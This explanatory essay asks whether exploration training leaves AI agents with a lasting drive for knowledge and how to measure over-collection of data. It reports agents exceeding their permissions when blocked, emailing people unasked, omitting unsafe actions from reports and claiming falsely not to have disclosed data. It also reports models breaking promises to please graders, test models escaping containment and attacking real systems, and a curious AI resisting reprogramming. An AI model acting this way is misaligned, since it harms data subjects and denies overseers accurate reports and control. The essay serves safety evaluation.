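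Trying the second action once at the start, and returning to the safe one if it fails, is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45, or about 0.59. This is more than 0.5, so the agent should experiment. If it tries the action at step 100 and gets nothing, however, the chance that the action will ever give a reward has fallen to 1 in 103, and another attempt is worth at most 0.46. A sensible agent stops trying the action at that point, even though it may be missing a large reward.

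This caution depends on the agent's initial beliefs. As Aslanides and colleagues note, bad ones can make AIXI perform poorly forever.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that never explores on its own. Most of the time it takes the actions with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs. Otherwise, it hands control to a mentor, such as a human pilot, and watches. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects to gain more information about the world and about how the mentor behaves.

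Mentee is proven to eventually do at least as well as its mentor, and to ask for help with a probability that falls to zero. The second result relies on Mentee starting with beliefs of finite entropy. This limits the total information it can expect to gain, so it can't keep expecting to learn a substantial amount from its mentor forever. The proofs assume that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the possibilities Mentee considers, and that Mentee effectively ignores rewards beyond some fixed distance in the future.

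The team tested Mentee in a 10-by-10 maze. Dispensers gave a reward of 1 three times in four, while an agent that entered a trap received −30 at every step from then on. Each tile had a 20% chance of being a trap. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward on average than its mentor and more than the three agents with optimality guarantees, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps.

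It is encouraging that Mentee outperformed a mentor that moves at random, since such a mentor can teach little beyond which moves to avoid. But the guarantee covers only Mentee's reward and how often it asks the mentor for help. Exploration is only as safe as the mentor, and Mentee can still cause a disaster when it acts on its own beliefs. For example, if the mentor is a pilot who has never flown some dangerous manoeuvre because nobody has thought of it, Mentee won't have learned that it is dangerous.

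Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to raising children. Parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that mistakes are recoverable, accepting a broken arm but not a broken neck. An engineer can similarly let an agent experiment only where every mistake can be undone.

### Musk's proposal

In 2023 Elon Musk, who had just founded the AI company xAI, suggested that curiosity could make a powerful AI safe. He said that a maximally curious AI, one trying to understand the universe, would favour humanity because "humanity is just much more interesting than not". He compared Earth with Mars, which he thinks is far less interesting.

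Musk preferred building an AI that values knowledge above all to programming morality into one, because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use. He also worried that a system trained to be good might easily flip into the opposite, which people call the Waluigi effect after Luigi's villainous double in the Mario video games.

Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He shares Musk's unease about locking one culture's morality into a machine, and grants that Musk's remarks might be a first draft or part of a larger plan. He doubts that the Waluigi effect is common. If it were, he adds, a curious AI could also flip to the opposite of its intended character and come to prefer boring moon dust to interesting cities.

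His main objection is that being interested in something is no reason to treat it well. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their curiosity rarely benefits the flies. A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or make half of humanity suffer as a control group. It might also dissect a few thousand people to work out the basic principles, then study simulations instead.

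Information gain measures what an agent learns and has no term for what happens to the thing it learns from. Suppose an agent that maximizes information gain expects to learn 1,000 more bits from watching a city, and 2,000 from taking the city apart and using its materials to build a particle accelerator. If it can't do both, it will build the accelerator.

Alexander also argues that interest runs out. Scientists have created colonies of contented rats, and once they learned what happened, they returned to less pleasant experiments. An AI might likewise study human flourishing for a while and then want to study something else. This follows mathematically for an information-seeking agent, because the information it can expect to gain about people is at most its initial uncertainty about them. Once it has gained that much, keeping them alive has no further value to it.

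His last objection is that nobody knows how to give an AI this goal. Trainers can reward actions that look curious, but several different goals would produce those actions. He imagines an AI that explores ruins in Guatemala and sends probes to the moons of Neptune, and so passes every test. Its actual goal might be to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once powerful enough, it could achieve this by emptying the solar system, since no atoms would remain whose positions it could get wrong. Or it might value complexity and replace people with random noise because noise is more complex.

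The theory of knowledge-seeking agents shows that these last two failures aren't inherent in curiosity. An agent that values certainty would be drawn to emptying the solar system, and one that values surprise would be drawn to noise, but an information-seeking agent has no reason to pursue either. This helps only if developers can give an agent exactly that goal. Whether ordinary training would produce any lasting drive for knowledge is a separate question. Even if the developers succeed, the fruit-fly objection and the loss of interest remain.

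### What can be said for it

The best defence of Musk's idea is that destroying something unique also destroys information. An information-seeking agent that gives enough weight to the distant future won't burn a library it hasn't read. Unlike a library, a civilisation keeps growing as people invent things, change their minds and have children, so there might always be more to learn. On this view an AI would learn most by leaving people alone, because interference would spoil what it was trying to observe.

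A knowledge-seeking agent also needs a real world to study. An agent that can satisfy its goal with a delusion box cares about the outside world only as a threat to the box. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent aims to know as much as possible at some distant time, so it has a reason to be patient.

This defence shows that a curious AI might have a reason to keep people around for some time, but the strength of that reason depends on the AI's limits. An ideal agent with unlimited computing power can work out every consequence of what it already knows. Once it had measured people and their surroundings in enough detail, it could predict everything they would do, apart from the effects of pure chance, which carry no information about how the world works. Living people would stay informative only to an agent that couldn't take those measurements or do those calculations, so the reason to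 keep them around would weaken as the AI improved.

Even an agent with a permanent interest in people could keep them in captivity and experiment on them, because an experiment often reveals more than watching does.

Mistakes in choosing the AI's goal would also be hard to correct. Alexander points out that if Musk built an AI to follow orders, he could order it to be curious, and tell it to stop if it started dissecting people. If he made curiosity its basic goal, he would still have chosen the AI's values for everyone, but he couldn't change his mind. Ring and Orseau's analysis supports this, since an agent that values only knowledge has a reason to stop anyone from rewriting its program.

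Alexander thinks that understanding the universe would be an admirable goal for an AI, as long as it isn't the whole plan for keeping the AI safe. The agent Mentee is a small example of curiosity with a limited role. It decides when to ask for help based on how much information it expects to gain, but the mentor decides which experiments to carry out.

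## Judging whether exploration training could leave a lasting drive

Musk hoped that developers could give an AI a lasting wish to understand the universe. Developers who use exploration bonuses worry that they might create such a wish by accident, then release an agent that seeks knowledge its task doesn't require. Nobody has yet shown this happening, but there are serious arguments that it could and that it couldn't, and some experiments test individual steps of those arguments.

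### Four possible results

Suppose designers train a delivery robot with a bonus for entering unfamiliar rooms, then set the bonus to zero. If the bonus had no lasting effect, the robot would act like one trained on the same task without it. But a robot trained without the bonus may also look into rooms if that helps it find parcels, so looking alone doesn't show that the bonus had a lasting effect.

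The bonus might instead leave an exploratory habit, a learned tendency to look around that persists without being aimed at any goal. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes an example, credited to Alex Turner, of an AI that grabs trash whenever its trash detector responds near the centre of its view. The delivery robot might have a similar habit, such as "if there is a half-open door ahead, go through it". It would then enter a room it had left a minute ago, but roll past a closed cupboard full of things it had never seen.

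A delivery robot that seeks information instrumentally looks into a room when it expects the detour to save more time than it takes. Once it knows where the parcels are, it stops looking. A robot with a terminal drive for knowledge would give up some deliveries to learn things that have nothing to do with parcels. If someone locked the rooms, it would look for another way in.

The four results predict different behaviour once the bonus is gone:

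| What remains | Useful information at a small cost | Useless information, free | Useless information at a cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing lasting | Same as without a bonus | Same as without a bonus | Same as without a bonus |
| Exploratory habit | Looks if the scene resembles training | Looks if the scene resembles training | Looks if the scene resembles training |
| Instrumental information-seeking | Looks | Has no reason to look | Doesn't look |
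| Terminal drive for knowledge | Looks | Looks | Looks if the price is low enough |

Only the last column distinguishes a terminal drive from instrumental information-seeking when the agent has something better to do. Even there, a habit can look like a drive. Raising the penalty for exploring or blocking the agent's usual route can help tell them apart, because a drive depends on how much there is left to learn, while a habit is triggered by familiar surroundings. Real policies may also mix the four, relying on habit in some situations and careful calculation in others.

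### How curiosity could harden into a goal

Hubinger and colleagues set out the general argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training selects a policy for its behaviour. If the policy works by searching for actions that serve some goal, that goal only has to produce good scores during training, and it can differ from the one the designers intended. In one of their examples, a robot trained to keep a floor free of dust instead learns the goal of getting dust into its vacuum cleaner. It cleans the floor as well as a robot with the intended goal would, until it finds an easier source of dust.

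Applied to curiosity, the argument runs as follows:

1. Training strengthens whatever led to reward, including things the designers never meant to reward.
2. Looking around leads to reward in almost every environment. The bonus pays for it directly, and the task pays for it whenever the information helps.
3. As long as looking pays, a policy that wants the task done and a policy that wants to know things can earn the same reward. Training then gives neither an advantage.
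4. "Find out more" may be easier to learn than an estimate of what each piece of information is worth, so the policy may come to value knowledge itself.
5. After the designers withdraw the bonus, further training removes this goal only where it costs reward.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann argue similarly in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). They expect policies to learn goals that were correlated with reward across many training tasks. Subgoals that help with almost any task, such as gathering resources, are strong candidates because they come up so often. Gaining knowledge is at least as widely useful, so it is a strong candidate too.

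The fourth step is the weakest, because a policy can keep looking for information without valuing it for its own sake. Experiments support the first two steps fairly well, and the third follows from how training works.

### Traits that ride along with reward

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give an exact account of how training spreads behaviour that the reward never mentions. They borrow the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that anyone can read off an agent's output, it is

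change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, s)

Here s measures how strongly one attempt shows the trait, and ω is the attempt's probability after a training update divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive if the update tends to make attempts that show more of the trait more likely.

Suppose an agent succeeds in half of its attempts. It opens an unnecessary file in 60% of its successes and 20% of its failures, or 40% of attempts overall. An update makes each success 1.1 times as likely and each failure 0.9 times as likely. The agent now opens an unnecessary file in 0.5 × 1.1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 42% of attempts, even though the reward never depended on opening the file. Perhaps the agent opens more files when it is being thorough, and thoroughness helps it succeed.

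Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on arithmetic questions with four answer options. Each question came with a hint from the user, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was right. When the hints were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every hint, including wrong ones in a separate test. When the hints were right 25% of the time, which is no better than guessing, or 10% of the time, they had almost no effect by the end of training.

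The model learned to follow hints because doing so had gone with reward, and it kept following them when they led to wrong answers, as the first two steps predict. This doesn't show that the model valued agreeing with people, since following hints had been a good way to get answers right in training and the model had no indication that the test was different.

The same equation shows that training can be slow to remove a leftover habit that does little harm. Suppose an agent looks around in half of its attempts and succeeds in 89% of those, compared with 90% of the others. If each update makes successes 1% more likely, the rate of looking around falls by only about 0.02 percentage points per update. Cutting it from 50% to 10% would take roughly 2,300 updates.

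These figures count every success equally, but a real update doesn't. When training changes a network's response to one situation, it also changes its response to similar ones, so a harmless trait can drift. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way to account for changes between two saved versions of a model, but it can't forecast a whole training run.

Traits that designers deliberately reward can also spread to new situations. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and risk awareness in realistic situations covering health, science and education, and the effect carried over to evaluations outside the training data. Exploration bonuses also deliberately reward a behaviour, but their effect may not spread as far, because most are applied in a single game or a set of maths problems.

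### When a means outlives its use

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) describes the best-known example, in which an agent was trained to fetch a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent ran past it to the end. Running right had earned the same reward as seeking the coin, so training had not distinguished between the two goals.

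Another of their games is more relevant to curiosity because the agent learned to seek a means of access even when it was no longer useful. The agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce during training, so picking up every key was a good policy. In a test with more keys than chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could never use.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) reports a version with questions instead of keys. Shah and colleagues gave a language model a prompt containing worked examples in which it had to ask the user for two unknown numbers before completing a sum. Given a sum with no unknowns, the model still asked a needless question first, such as what 6 was. It learned this from the prompt, without any reinforcement learning or exploration bonus.

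Both results fit an exploratory habit as well as they fit a drive. The key-collecting agent might value keys, or it might head for any key it sees. An agent that valued information would be unlikely to ask what 6 is, since the answer tells it nothing, so that question is better evidence of a habit than of a drive for information.

### What reward-seeking research adds

Two recent lines of work study a different possible by-product of training, an agent that aims at the reward process itself. Neither tests curiosity, but both address the same difficulty of determining what a policy aims at when several aims produce the same behaviour.

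In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about their graders, the programs that score their outputs. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, while the other set swapped these preferences. A model that seeks the grader's reward should follow the grader's preference in both cases, so the two copies should act differently.

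The team applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. One test forced the model to choose between completing a task and keeping a promise to its supervisor. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In tests of coding style, the models also followed the grader's preference more often as training went on. When other authorities conflicted, the models' choices showed little or no trend.

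The result makes the hardening argument more plausible in one respect, because it shows that reinforcement learning can make a policy increasingly responsive to something outside the stated task. But Højmark and colleagues say their measure can't distinguish an agent that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants approval to protect another goal. This is the distinction that matters most for curiosity. The result also may not generalize. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce it with the open model Olmo 3 and found no effect.

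An agent that explores because it expects a reward for exploring will stop when it learns that the bonus has ended, whereas one that values knowledge itself would have a reason to continue. If training pushes agents towards valuing reward, it may push them away from valuing knowledge.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes a framework by van der Weij and colleagues for explaining why some traits spread during training. The framework divides the change in a trait into separate training pressures. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is varied enough.

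Gathering information also helps in many environments, so the same pressure should favour it. But training can favour a strategy without making it a goal. A commenter on *Physics of RL* points out that arithmetic probably generalises well too, and nobody concludes that a model trained on varied tasks will want to do arithmetic for its own sake.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* observes that rival theories of what AIs will want share one justification, which is that an AI with any of those motives would behave in ways that training rewards. Selecting on behaviour therefore doesn't settle which motive an AI develops, but the policy's starting point may. A toy model in Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* has "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which patterns that are already common gain the most. A language model is trained on a great deal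 of writing by and about curious people, so it may begin with something closer to a curious character than a game-playing network, which starts with random weights and has no motives to strengthen. An exploration bonus might therefore produce a lasting drive more easily in a language model, though no experiment has tested this.

### The case against a lasting drive

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, an online supplement to their 2025 book on superintelligence, that an agent can get all the benefits of curiosity without being curious. It only has to estimate the value of information, which is how much better it expects to do if it finds something out.

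Suppose an old slot machine always pays 0.5. A new one pays 1 every time with probability 0.3, and otherwise never pays. With n plays left, trying the new machine once changes the expected total by

0.3 × 0.5n − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.15n − 0.35

This is positive for three or more plays and negative for two. An agent that makes this calculation explores early and stops when too few plays remain for the information to make up for the reward it expects to lose by exploring. An agent that valued information for its own sake might try the new machine even on its last play.

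One objection is that useful discoveries are often impossible to foresee. Someone might dig up an odd patch of ground out of curiosity and find treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an agent could notice how often such investigations have paid off and set aside some effort for them. It could always investigate a strange squawk from the bathroom, but check discoloured soil only when that takes little effort. They think human curiosity allocates this effort badly. People were long satisfied with stories about Thor as an explanation for lightning, and many students find the more useful mathematics dull.

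They add that an agent without curiosity would have no reason to acquire it. An agent that wants to fill the universe with titanium cubes would make fewer cubes if it spent time enjoying discoveries. They compare adopting curiosity to taking a pill that makes you love opening car doors, when you already open them whenever you need to get in.

This is a strong argument against the idea that any intelligent agent must become curious, but it applies less to an agent whose designers rewarded it for exploring. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that language models might get some instrumental strategies mixed into their terminal values, as humans did. In a footnote, they allow that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts and desires about information, though they don't expect these to look much like human curiosity.

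They also suggest that an AI that starts out with a basic curiosity drive might replace it with the more efficient calculation. That seems right if the drive is a habit that serves only as a crude way to get useful information, but it's less convincing if the drive is terminal. By their own reasoning about the titanium cubes, an agent that values discovery for its own sake would see that giving up the drive leads to fewer discoveries, and would keep it. They allow for this with an exception for AIs that prefer to do the work "in an emotional way".

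Alex Turner's objection starts from how the update works. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that people wrongly picture reward as something the agent is trying to get. In the simplest training algorithms, the weights change according to

change in weights ∝ advantage × gradient of log π(action)

where π(action) is the probability the policy gave the action. The advantage, calculated from the reward, sets the size and direction of the change. The formula contains nothing that tells the policy to want reward. On Turner's account, training shapes a collection of patterns that respond to particular situations, and the pattern of grabbing trash is one of them.

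If he is right, a curiosity bonus could produce a collection of exploratory habits rather than an agent that wants the bonus or novelty. His argument removes one reason to expect a drive for knowledge, but it doesn't rule one out, because a learned pattern could represent "things I don't know yet" and steer the agent towards them. Whether such a drive forms has to be tested by experiment.

The way most bonuses work is another reason to doubt that exploration training leaves a lasting drive. A separate program tracks the visit counts or prediction errors, and the policy usually doesn't receive them as input. For example, while room 12 is new, training reinforces going there, and when that bonus fades, training reinforces going on to room 15. The policy can learn to go to each room without learning the rule "go wherever is new". It can follow that rule only if it can recognise what is new from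 its observations or memory.

A policy could learn the general rule more easily if it had a memory and received a bonus that reset every episode, as in Never Give Up, or if it trained in many different environments. These designs also produce the most capable explorers, but designers who want to avoid a lasting drive should be most careful with them.

Well-made bonuses also fade, so late in training there is little reward for looking, and training on the task has more opportunity to correct wasteful exploration. This protects against a lasting drive only if the bonus does fade, and Mark and colleagues measured bonuses that didn't. Withdrawing a bonus abruptly changes the training objective, which can have its own effects. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* names three patterns that may form when objectives change: generalists, conditional policies and a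 turnover of strategies. A conditional policy would be the hardest to notice, because it might look well behaved throughout the final phase and explore again when it meets something that resembles the earlier phase.

### Why animal curiosity is a poor comparison

Natural selection seems to have given animals a lasting curiosity drive, but the comparison with a curiosity bonus is less direct if Steven Byrnes's account of the brain is right. Byrnes studies how an AI built on the same principles as the brain might behave. His series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) separates the parts of the brain that learn during a lifetime from the parts, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, that evolution has equipped with innate drives. He treats curiosity as one of those drives.

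On this view, people stay curious because their brains never stop rewarding them for it. Human curiosity is therefore weak evidence about whether an agent would stay curious after its designers removed the bonus.

An agent that keeps learning after release with its exploration bonus switched on would have a lasting source of curiosity even if training had not hardened curiosity into a lasting drive, because its designers would have built one in. Byrnes thinks the designers of a brain-like AI might have good reason to do this, since the drive helps a learner acquire knowledge before it can work out what is worth knowing. Anyone judging a deployed agent should therefore ask whether it is still learning, and from what reward.

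### Policies that keep exploring without a bonus

The most direct evidence of persistence comes from Pathak and colleagues. They trained a policy to play the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* on curiosity alone, then ran it on two later levels without changing its weights. No bonus could influence it there. The table gives the average distance it covered, with three comparisons:

| Policy | Level 2 | Level 3 |
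|---|---|---|
| Trained on Level 1, run unchanged | 32 | 319 |
| Trained on Level 1, then on the new level | 466 | 98 |
| Trained only on the new level, for as long as the Level 1 training | 400 | 12 |
| Trained only on the new level, for longer | 456 | 42 |

All the training used the curiosity reward. On Level 3, the unchanged policy got much further than policies trained there from scratch, despite new enemies and a different layout. It had clearly learned something from the curiosity reward that lasted without it.

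The most likely explanation is that the policy learned a skill. In this game, new scenery is nearly always to the right, so a curious policy learns to run right, jump over gaps and avoid enemies. These moves cover distance on any similar level, whether or not the player wants to see what comes next. The coin-seeking agent made much the same mistake. Pathak and colleagues also found that the policy hardly moved on Level 2, which they attributed to the level's night-time appearance, since the other two levels take place in daylight. If a change of colours can stop the behaviour, then the behaviour depends heavily on familiar scenes, as a habit would.

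The policy also had no other task during the test, so it gave up nothing by moving on. Its behaviour therefore doesn't show how much performance on another task it would give up to see new scenery.

On Level 3, the agent reached a point it couldn't get past, ran out of new things to see and earned almost no curiosity reward. With more training, its policy got worse, and its average distance fell from 319 to 98. Pathak and colleagues compare this to boredom, but a simpler description is that continued updates weakened a skill that reward no longer maintained. This is a little evidence against a self-sustaining drive, although the agent had no task reward either, and ordinarily a task reward would remain after the bonus was withdrawn.

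In the 3D maze, an agent trained on curiosity alone in one map, then received a task reward in another map with unfamiliar wall textures. It learned faster and scored higher than an agent that trained only on the second map with both the curiosity and task rewards. Here the skill carried over to a new goal, which is what designers want from curiosity.

Other agents learn how to explore during training and then explore with fixed weights, which researchers call meta-learning. *RL²* (Duan and colleagues, 2016) describes an early example, a network with memory trained on many different slot-machine problems and mazes. The network received its recent actions and rewards as inputs, and its memory carried over from one episode to the next in the same maze. With its weights fixed after training, it searched an unfamiliar maze in the first episode and usually took a shorter route to the target in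 the second. It had no novelty bonus, but learned to explore because exploring early led to more task reward later.

This is a lasting ability to explore, and it goes beyond the Mario policy in that the agent's behaviour depends on what it has found out. The agent stops searching when it has what it needs, as it should according to the slot machine calculation. An agent that valued knowledge for its own sake would have a reason to visit the rest of the maze. The language model that Tajwar and colleagues trained to ask questions is similar, since its training also favoured quick success.

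But these agents stopped exploring partly because every extra step of exploration delayed the reward during training. We therefore can't infer from them what an agent would do if exploring had never delayed the reward, or if a bonus had rewarded it. Duan and colleagues also saw their agent sometimes fail to use what it had learned and search again in the second episode. A memory failure would explain the repeated search, which an observer who knew nothing about the network could easily mistake for curiosity.

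### From knowledge to access

People worry about a drive for knowledge mainly because of what an agent might do to satisfy it, such as keeping a password, asking for wider permissions or copying a database. An ideal knowledge-seeker would do such things whenever they led to more information.

Concluding that a trained policy would seek permissions to get information takes more support than concluding this about an ideal knowledge-seeker. The policy must recognise that a permission leads to information, be able to plan the steps in between, and be interested in the kind of information that the permission protects. Modern language models plainly meet the first two conditions, since they know what passwords are for and can carry out long tasks. The third is usually an assumption. For example, a bonus for unusual solutions to maths problems gives a model no practice in gaining access to anything.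 Nor is there evidence that curiosity about game screens would extend to payroll records in the case of a policy that couldn't cope with a night-time level of the same game.

In some environments, though, a bonus can train an agent to seek access directly. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent rewarded for entering new rooms earns more if it first picks up keys, so training strengthens picking up keys whatever the agent's goals are. Similarly, an agent given a novelty bonus for reading new documents on a company's network would earn more after obtaining new permissions, and it could learn to request them as a routine. If it kept requesting them after the bonus ended, the learned routine could explain this without a terminal drive.

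An agent can behave the same way without an exploration bonus if it seeks information as a means to another goal, and it may explore a great deal. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants only to eat the tastiest cheesecake. It uses up a whole galaxy testing recipes, then stops exploring for ever.

An agent with more access than its task requires may be following a habit, calculating that the access might be useful, or seeking knowledge for its own sake, which would be a terminal drive. Each cause needs a different remedy. Further training that penalizes needless requests should weaken a habit, and an agent that calculates will request less access if its reward accounts for the burden on other people. Neither measure is sure to work on an agent with a terminal drive. If it were capable enough, it could learn to hold back while access was penalized and seek it again once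 the penalty was removed.

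## Testing whether an agent gathers more than its task needs

Over-acquisition means obtaining data or access that the task doesn't require. An evaluator can measure it from a log of the agent's actions. Finding the cause is harder, because an agent that seeks knowledge for its own sake and an agent that queries databases carelessly can produce the same log.

### Fixing the minimum in advance

In *PrivacyPeek*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten language-model agents on 1,182 tasks from 16 areas, including healthcare, finance and customer support. No task involved an attacker. Before running any model, the team wrote down the minimum that each task needed, including the sources, data fields, dates and file formats. An item belonged to the minimum only if the agent couldn't do the task correctly without it, so anything useful only for double-checking counted as excess. An agent could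 complete every task without exceeding the minimum.

Each task tested for one kind of excess:

| Kind of excess | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated file with an ordinary name | 217 | Opening a staff roster while checking a patient's glucose |
| Unrelated file whose name suggests secrets | 158 | Opening a file of passwords while checking a patient's glucose |
| Same document in another format | 145 | Opening a loan spreadsheet when the user named the written report |
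| Records from outside the period | 138 | Loading a patient's full history when the user asked about today |
| Extra fields | 218 | Requesting a whole patient record to get two laboratory values |
| Source marked confidential | 163 | Reading a judge's notes, despite a warning, while reviewing a case file |
| Evidence for a sensitive inference | 143 | Retrieving purchases that suggest pregnancy when the user asked for a loyalty balance |

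The records were invented, but the agents had working tools to search and read them. Each task allowed up to six steps. A program then searched everything the tools had returned for protected items beyond the minimum needed for the task. The exposure rate is the share of tasks in which the program found at least one such item. Seeing a file's name in a list didn't count.

| Agent's model | Tasks completed | Exposure rate | Exposure rate in completed tasks |
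|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.5% | 6.8% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 71.3% | 10.6% | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8% | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 79.5% | 18.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85.7% | 20.6% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 80.0% | 21.1% | 23.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.8% | 27.8% | 30.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.6% | 29.4% | 30.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.0% | 48.2% | 48.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.5% | 52.0% | 53.9% |

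These models are no longer the latest, so the rates are a poor guide to what current agents do. The method still applies to any agent whose tool calls an evaluator can record.

Anyone reading only the agents' answers would have missed most of the excess collection. In almost two-thirds of the tasks where Claude Sonnet 4 collected something protected, its answer to the user included none of it.

### Completing the task and showing restraint

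Across the ten agents, the rank correlation between task completion and exposure was 0.82, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. More capable agents may collect more because they try more things. But an agent that can't get its tools to work receives little data of any kind, which can look like restraint. Counting only completed tasks raised every agent's exposure rate by at most about three percentage points.

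Ten agents from four model families are too few to establish a general rule, and GPT-5.1 is a clear exception because it completed nearly as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 with less than half the exposure.

The Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes also found that competence and careful handling of data can come apart. Baek, Noh and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), describe their joint test of three agents on 12 ordinary tasks, such as onboarding employees, processing refunds and booking flights. They looked for five kinds of failure:

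- not recognising sensitive data
- giving information to the wrong audience
- breaking a data policy
- collecting or passing on more than the task needed
- going outside the task's boundaries

The institutes scored correctness and safety separately, using 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria per task. Each institute built its own test environment and ran every agent ten times on every task. Between 15% and 58% of runs were fully correct and fully safe, depending on the agent, the task set and the institute.

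In one task, a pushy customer asked about a delayed laptop and demanded details of the supplier. In Singapore's runs, two of the agents met every correctness criterion in every run but failed at least one safety criterion each time. The third agent was safe in all ten runs and almost as correct, so an agent can do this task well without mishandling data. These scores don't measure how often the agents gathered more than they needed, because many of the safety criteria concern what the agents sent to other people.

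The test also shows two ways to misjudge an agent. One agent was asked to summarise a list of software issues but read only their titles. The automated judge praised it for avoiding the sensitive data, but a human reviewer pointed out that it had skipped the part of the task that would have tested it. Another agent disclosed a customer's internal risk flags to that customer, then reported that it hadn't. Evaluators should therefore publish exposure alongside task completion, and rely on the log of actions instead of the agent's own account.

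### When something blocks the task

If agents over-collect because they are determined to finish, they should collect more when something gets in their way. In *Agent Meltdowns* (2026), Jha, Triedman and colleagues gave agents simple jobs, such as summarising a file or fetching data from a website, and simulated harmless errors such as a missing page or a denied permission. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs with errors (64.9%), the agent did at least one thing the team rated as medium or high risk. Many agents searched unrelated files or websites. One agent couldn't download a dataset because the site was limiting requests, so it widened its search until it found the site owner's résumé. It then emailed the owner without permission and searched the owner's code repositories.

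The team also ran the tasks without errors and found one medium-risk action and no high-risk ones in 406 successful runs. Errors made runs two to three times as long, and the runs with unsafe actions were longer on average than the other runs with errors.

This suggests that agents explored mainly to get past the obstacle. An agent with a drive to gather information for its own sake would also have had reason to explore when nothing went wrong. But the evidence against such a drive is limited, because the team counted unsafe actions, and reading harmless files out of curiosity would not have affected the count.

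The software that connects a model to its tools also made a large difference. When a web page was missing, GPT-5 searched the web in ways the team considered excessive in 83 of 120 runs with one such program and none of 120 with another. Comparing two models therefore requires running both in the same software. The agents also omitted about half of their unsafe actions from their final reports to the user.

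### The 2026 incidents

In 2026 several organisations disclosed that models under test had entered, or tried to enter, real outside systems. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's agents found a way out of their containment, Anthropic and Meta had accidentally connected their models to the internet, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had allowed internet access on purpose.

Anthropic first suggested that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic conceded that it shouldn't have relied on what the models said they believed. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which the models explained away evidence that the systems were real, and to recklessness in pursuing the assigned task. It found no evidence of goals beyond that task.

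Anthropic tested these explanations by replaying parts of the runs with altered evidence. One model attacked much less often when it saw clues that it lacked authorisation. Another hardly changed its behaviour until the evidence that it was on the real internet became unambiguous. These replays are better evidence of motive than a model's own explanation, though Anthropic was assessing its own models. A drive for knowledge would be hard to detect in these incidents, because almost anything the models found might have helped them with the task.

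AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. In August, AISI wasn't sure when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Cyber Daily reports that AISI had mistakenly given the models tasks with no apparent solution, and that it thought this had pushed them towards more transgressive attempts.

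If the models acted as they did because the solution was missing, their behavior is consistent with reckless pursuit of the task, as are Anthropic's findings. In October AISI published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why one of the models pursued an unsanctioned attack.

### Four explanations for the same log

**A broad request is the easiest to make.** In PrivacyPeek's tasks about extra fields, an agent could request everything with a single asterisk, or look up the field names and list the ones it needed. In another task, Claude Sonnet 4 had to check one bank customer's loan application. Its text search also returned another applicant's record, including a note about his immigration status, though the agent needn't have had any interest in him.

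**The agent misjudges what is relevant.** Test designers know which file holds the answer, but the agent has to guess. If opening another file carries no penalty and has a 1% chance of improving the answer, the task alone justifies opening it. PrivacyPeek would still count the file as excess.

**The agent pursues the task recklessly.** It knows it is going too far, or doesn't check whether it is, because it expects the information to help it finish. This explanation best fits the runs with simulated errors and the 2026 incidents.

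**The agent wants the information.** It would then have a reason to look even when the information couldn't help with the task.

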